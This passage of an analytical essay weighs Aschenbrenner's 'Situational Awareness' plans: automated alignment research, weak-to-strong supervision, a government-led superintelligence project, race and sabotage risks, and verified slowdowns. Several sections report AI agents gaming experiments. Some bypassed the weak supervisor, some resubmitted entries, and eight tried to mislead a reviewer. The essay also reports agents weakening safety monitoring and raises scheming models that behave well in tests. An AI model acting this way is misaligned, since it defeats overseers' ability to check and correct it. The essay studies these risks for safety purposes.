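With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on reward modelling, where the model predicts which chatbot answers people prefer. This matters because RLHF relies on such predictions. Burns and colleagues also warned that their setup might be too easy. GPT-4 had already seen human-level work in its training text, but there are no examples of superhuman work for a future model to learn from. A future model may also know human thinking so well that it copies its supervisors' errors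 more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

Two of the co-authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, returned to the problem at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), they, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

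Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on programming, with a PGR of only 0.47. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the weak supervisor. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

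### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the danger that superintelligence could escape human control. He published his *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* on June 6, 2024, two days after the series appeared. He wrote it in his own name, but another MIRI employee, in *Situational Awareness Summarized*, called it representative of views at MIRI.

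Bensinger shares much of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He thinks superintelligence is more likely 5 or 15 years away than 50, and that the labs aren't serious about the danger. But he sees no realistic way to control such systems that soon, and he expects everyone to die if anyone builds one on the field's current path. Aschenbrenner's plan needs several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, some on problems nobody has identified yet. Alignment research has moved more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI capabilities have advanced faster. Bensinger would rather have governments ban smarter-than-human AI worldwide until the science is ready.

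Aschenbrenner opposes even a pause. His disagreement with Bensinger is mostly about how likely alignment is to fail. At a 5% risk, a ban that rivals might break can look worse than going ahead, but at 90% almost any ban looks better. Neither derives such a probability. Bensinger's reply is short and doesn't examine the research bets one by one. Aschenbrenner is optimistic partly because current models generalize well, but he admits that this may not carry over to vastly superhuman ones. The April 2026 results weaken the argument from the field's slow progress so far, at least for problems where success can be clearly scored.

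### Can people check the research?

The second stage works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that whether they can depends on the kind of research. Some projects try to improve a metric, such as how often a model deceives its users. Others test explanations by running further experiments, as in ordinary science. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both, since alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals and repeat experiments at computer speed.

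He worries more about conceptual research, which includes imagining new ways for AI to fail and building the overall argument that a system is safe. Reviewers can't test such work before they have to rely on it, so they can only think and argue about it. People have a poor record of settling questions this way, as long-running disputes in philosophy show.

The plan also looks circular. People would trust a superintelligence because of safety research done by its predecessor, and they would trust that predecessor because of research done by an earlier one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this chain could fail even if no system tries to deceive anyone. Training on human approval favours research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people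 wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

Papers that each seem sound can together support a false conclusion if they share a mistaken assumption. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the risk in every paper comes from the same assumption, the chance is 10%. Papers by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not notice. Later experiments would expose the mistake in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

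Carlsmith has a good reply to the charge of circularity. People don't need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics, and similarly they may not need to solve the conceptual problems of alignment to build an AI that can work on them. They could start with experiments whose results they can check, and use these to improve their methods of checking. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded, the method would have helped them judge work in a subject they couldn't assess alone.

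The chain would then start from evidence that people had checked, so the plan isn't circular in principle, but it's less clear whether it would work in practice. Carlsmith concedes that someone must still combine the evidence into a judgement about risk, and Bowkis and colleagues expect some of the most dangerous errors at this step. A scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, could also behave well in every experiment. Carlsmith thinks the first models capable of doing this research may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models.

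### Automated researchers on ten known failures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test of automated alignment research, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It covered ten failures with established benchmarks, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents never saw. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

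For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also each had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

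The improvements were partial, and the training may have weakened the models' other abilities. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, compares the models' other abilities before and after training in detail. Their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

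Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to Aschenbrenner's second stage. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had optimized for the same audit that graded the result, and the difference in ability between the two models was tiny compared with the gap that Aschenbrenner wants automated researchers to cross.

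The monitors flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

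The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. A new kind of failure has no benchmark for agents to work on. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked independently for days, which would make each experiment far slower than a half-hour training run. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities. They also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning, which the models in Aschenbrenner's scenario would undergo.

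Other work from late 2026 gives more reason for caution. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that an AI system can write training data that passes a safety screen but still makes another model misaligned. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work.

### What a slower transition would change

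In Aschenbrenner's scenario, algorithms improve by five OOMs in a year. A lab that wants high confidence in its alignment methods before each OOM would have about ten weeks to establish it each time. It would have almost nine months at the recent pace of about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, which Ho and colleagues' results imply, and a little over four months at twice that pace. Ten weeks is plenty for experiments like those of August 2026, but it may be too short for a study that requires observing agents over many runs that each last days.

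The second stage depends most on the one-year explosion. People would have to hand most alignment research to AI systems because they couldn't do a decade's worth of it themselves in a year. If the same progress took ten years, they could use AI mainly for work they knew how to check, and could try each generation in limited settings before building the next. Labs would also have less need to shift much of their compute to alignment all at once. Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable even for a lab that already has good automated alignment researchers.

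The first stage is needed however fast AI improves. RLHF fails when systems become too capable for people to judge, whether that takes one year or twenty. Better oversight, interpretability, adversarial testing and the outer defences would be just as useful in a slow transition. More time alone would not enable reviewers to recognize the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe, but it would give other researchers a chance to find them before a lab relied on the result.

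## Should a government-led project build superintelligence?

In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will lead an effort to build superintelligence, and he defends this as the best of several bad options. One reason he wants the government in charge is that he doubts competing labs would slow down for safety.

### How the labs would join the state

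Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the labs to resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though the government might nationalize the labs instead. The labs, the large cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture through defense contracts, and the labs would merge more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

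Aschenbrenner expects The Project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. By then, he thinks, leading scientists will agree that AGI is close, and something will have frightened officials in Washington, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He compares this to Covid, when most officials were dismissing the danger in early March 2020, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

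Democratic allies would pool their resources with the United States. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would bring their chip industries. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses.

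### Why Aschenbrenner wants it

Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft alone would justify The Project. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a complete copy of it, so a spy who stole them would have the superintelligence without doing the research. He thinks no company could keep Chinese intelligence out without government vetting, monitoring and physical protection. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort, China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab already.

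Aschenbrenner also wants superintelligence to be under a lawful chain of command, because he sees it as a weapon and would not trust a chief executive or a nonprofit board with it. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' governance failed the first time it was tested.

A single project could also delay a training run by three months if safety test results looked ambiguous, whereas competing labs would each fear that the others would go ahead. Finally, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of a few months could decide a war.

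Some of these reasons don't require a merger. Intelligence agencies could protect several labs at once, and a law could make all of them pause together. Aschenbrenner replies that regulation is too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. His case for one project therefore depends heavily on the intelligence explosion happening within a year.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", yet he also calls The Project the only sane option. The forecast and the recommendation need different evidence, because the government could take over and do the job badly, or fail to take over when it should. The forecast is also hard to disprove while it covers everything from defense contracts to nationalization. A fairer test would be whether the labs merge, Congress provides trillions, research moves to a secure site and allies form a coalition.

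### Is AI more like electricity or the bomb?

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) accepts that AGI is coming and that armies will need it, but he doubts that the government will take over its development. He considers nuclear weapons an outlier. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, electricity and computing, and those industries stayed mostly private. The government buys their products and keeps secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons.

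Tabarrok argues against Aschenbrenner using his own idea of unhobbling. On SWE-Bench, a test of real programming tasks, GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks by itself and 14% to 23% with the software that turned it into an agent called Devin. If a model depends so much on the software around it, the military could guard its own tools and data and leave the model to private companies.

The series' best reply is that AGI, as it defines the term, could do any remote job. It could build most of the missing tools itself, so a thief would need little besides the weights. Tabarrok's comparison fits the models of 2024 better than it fits an automated researcher. But it shows that military importance alone has rarely led a government to take over an industry.

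### Does the forecast create the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, argues that the series helps cause what it predicts. The essay draws on the theory of securitization. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to survival, so that emergency measures outside normal politics seem justified. If air pollution from a power plant near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile killed five people there, bombing the launch site would seem a real possibility, even though fewer people had died.

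The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers had responded to threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons and climate change. The powers tended to fail when leaders put their own nation's survival first. They did better on the ozone hole and biological weapons, where they treated the threat as shared. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that the series clearly puts national survival first, since it presents China as the main threat and takes only a few words to reject a pause.

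This framing could defeat one of The Project's purposes. Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China partly so that the United States can use some of it to work on safety. But officials who believe that national survival depends on the lead may refuse to give up any of it. They may also keep racing after the rival has stopped, as the United States did when it finished its atomic bomb three years after Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942.

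Aschenbrenner could answer that officials will recognize the military value of superintelligence whatever anyone writes, and that a government that prepares early will make fewer mistakes. But his series seems to have influenced the debate. *America's Superintelligence Project* credits it with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. In November 2024, five months after the series appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The timing doesn't prove that the series caused the recommendation.

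It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that it may start racing if its leaders come to believe that the United States is. China could have a secret programme, but its public behaviour is weak support for emergency measures.

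Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, objects to the race even if China joins it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he mainly criticizes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed a coalition of democracies much like Aschenbrenner's. Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control. He wants each country to set safety standards and develop only "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific tasks.

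His conclusion depends on how likely alignment is to fail, a question on which Aschenbrenner and Bensinger also disagree. Aschenbrenner answers that a lead would leave time to get alignment right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes the government would be willing to use the time for safety, and they see little sign of such willingness in the Trump administration.

### Sabotage and war

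A government project could start a war even if its engineers knew how to control superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. If China's leaders believe this too, they will see a US project as a threat to their country's survival. They would have to act before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers.

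Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States has no lead to use. If security is good enough to stop them, China has more reason to attack. China might not attack if it didn't understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. Hiding the project would also be difficult, because its power use, chip purchases and missing researchers would reveal it.

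Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise expect that rivals might turn to sabotage or attacks on data centers, and they call a single government-led project a "destabilizing bid for dominance". They prefer deterrence, in which each power holds back because it knows the others would sabotage any such bid.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger. He writes that the incentives for first strikes "will be tremendous" and wants the government to defend the data centers. His strongest reply is that American restraint wouldn't remove the threat, because if China went ahead alone, the United States would face the same crisis from a weaker position. Rendall and colleagues argue that China's leaders are unlikely to risk nuclear war to stop what looks like harmless research if they regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they would be more likely to take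 that risk once an intelligence explosion was plainly under way, and The Project is meant to carry one out.

### Who would control the project?

A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give enormous power to the few people who controlled it at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) weigh this danger against the benefits of merging Western AGI projects. A single project would be easier to secure and would end the race between Western labs. Its effect on the race with China is uncertain because a larger American lead might make China give up or try harder. Hadshar and Davidson find the overall balance very unclear but tentatively oppose a merger because it would concentrate power.

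Aschenbrenner replies that leaving superintelligence to private labs would be worse. He thinks a chief executive could then overthrow the government, whereas the army could already seize power but its institutions stop it from doing so. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials.

But those institutions work partly because a coup needs the cooperation of many people, and some of them would refuse. Aschenbrenner notes that a chief executive would not need the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose AI systems had replaced soldiers and officials. Existing constitutional checks would then protect the country only if someone had also built the AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and neither Senate confirmation nor public ownership would ensure that.

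*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralize. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to block training runs. Staff could trigger an emergency pause and would have a separate channel for resolving their safety objections. Other teams would estimate the risk of catastrophe and develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that leaders could abandon the race if alignment looked unachievable.

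Project leaders would also receive a report whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's safety framework used a factor of two. If effective compute grew by five OOMs a year, as in Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, it would double about every three weeks, and the board would have to judge a new report at least that often. The proposals deal seriously with pauses and dissent, but it is less clear whether a president would obey the board during a wartime emergency.

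Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, support a large public programme and agree that American leadership in AGI is vital, but they prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model because Apollo involved much more of society.

### What the government had done by December 2026

The Trump administration talks as if it were in an AI race. According to Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, the Department of Energy has called for a "new Manhattan Project" to win it. But the government has gained influence over the labs without taking charge of their research.

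A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

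These events fit neither forecast exactly. The government restricted general-purpose models themselves, which Tabarrok thought unnecessary, but it left them in private hands, as he expected. It also acted abruptly, and companies complied with requests that were only nominally voluntary, much as Aschenbrenner had imagined. But the power to delay a model's release does not let the government decide what a lab builds next.

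The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 also shows how separate the labs and the state remain. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This was a conflict between a customer and a supplier over terms of use. Under The Project, the government would make such decisions itself.

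Chip policy has sometimes gone against Aschenbrenner's advice. He wanted computing clusters built in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money". In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The government has also allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under some conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington is not consistently racing. Policy has since tightened in one respect. Exporters now need licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

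The leading labs still compete with one another, Congress has not appropriated trillions for a merged effort, and no allied coalition is building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so his forecast could still come true, but nothing yet meets his more concrete description of The Project.

### A verified slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes that the United States and China slow down together and verify that both keep the agreement. Aschenbrenner thinks rivalry makes such restraint unrealistic. Katzke and Futerman disagree. They think each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, and they illustrate this with a game in which a higher number is a better result for the country making the choice.

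| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a country needs only a little trust in its rival. But this threshold depends on the value of winning the race alone, which is set at 2 here. If winning were worth 9, a country should hold back only when *p* is above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Aschenbrenner would choose a high value because he thinks alignment is solvable and expects the United States to share the benefits. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because of the risks of war, loss of control and a coup.

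Verification matters because it changes what each side expects of the other. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders fear the two outcomes equally, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse their decision.

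Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Their argument looks less convincing in 2026, when labs use the same kinds of models for research and for paying customers. Large training runs may also become a poor warning sign. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year, and at that rate a lab could reach the same capability after three years with less than a two-hundredth of the compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An agreement would therefore have to slow research as well as limit the largest training runs, or it would delay superintelligence by only a few years.

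The Project doesn't avoid this problem, because Aschenbrenner also wants other countries to give up superintelligence, and someone would have to check that they had. The disagreement is about timing, since he would have the United States take the lead first and then negotiate from strength. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is evidence against that order. It failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave up theirs. Neither China nor the United States has superintelligence yet, so an agreement now would not require either to give it up. That is a good reason to try a verified slowdown before The Project, and to develop the means of verification now, since both plans need them.
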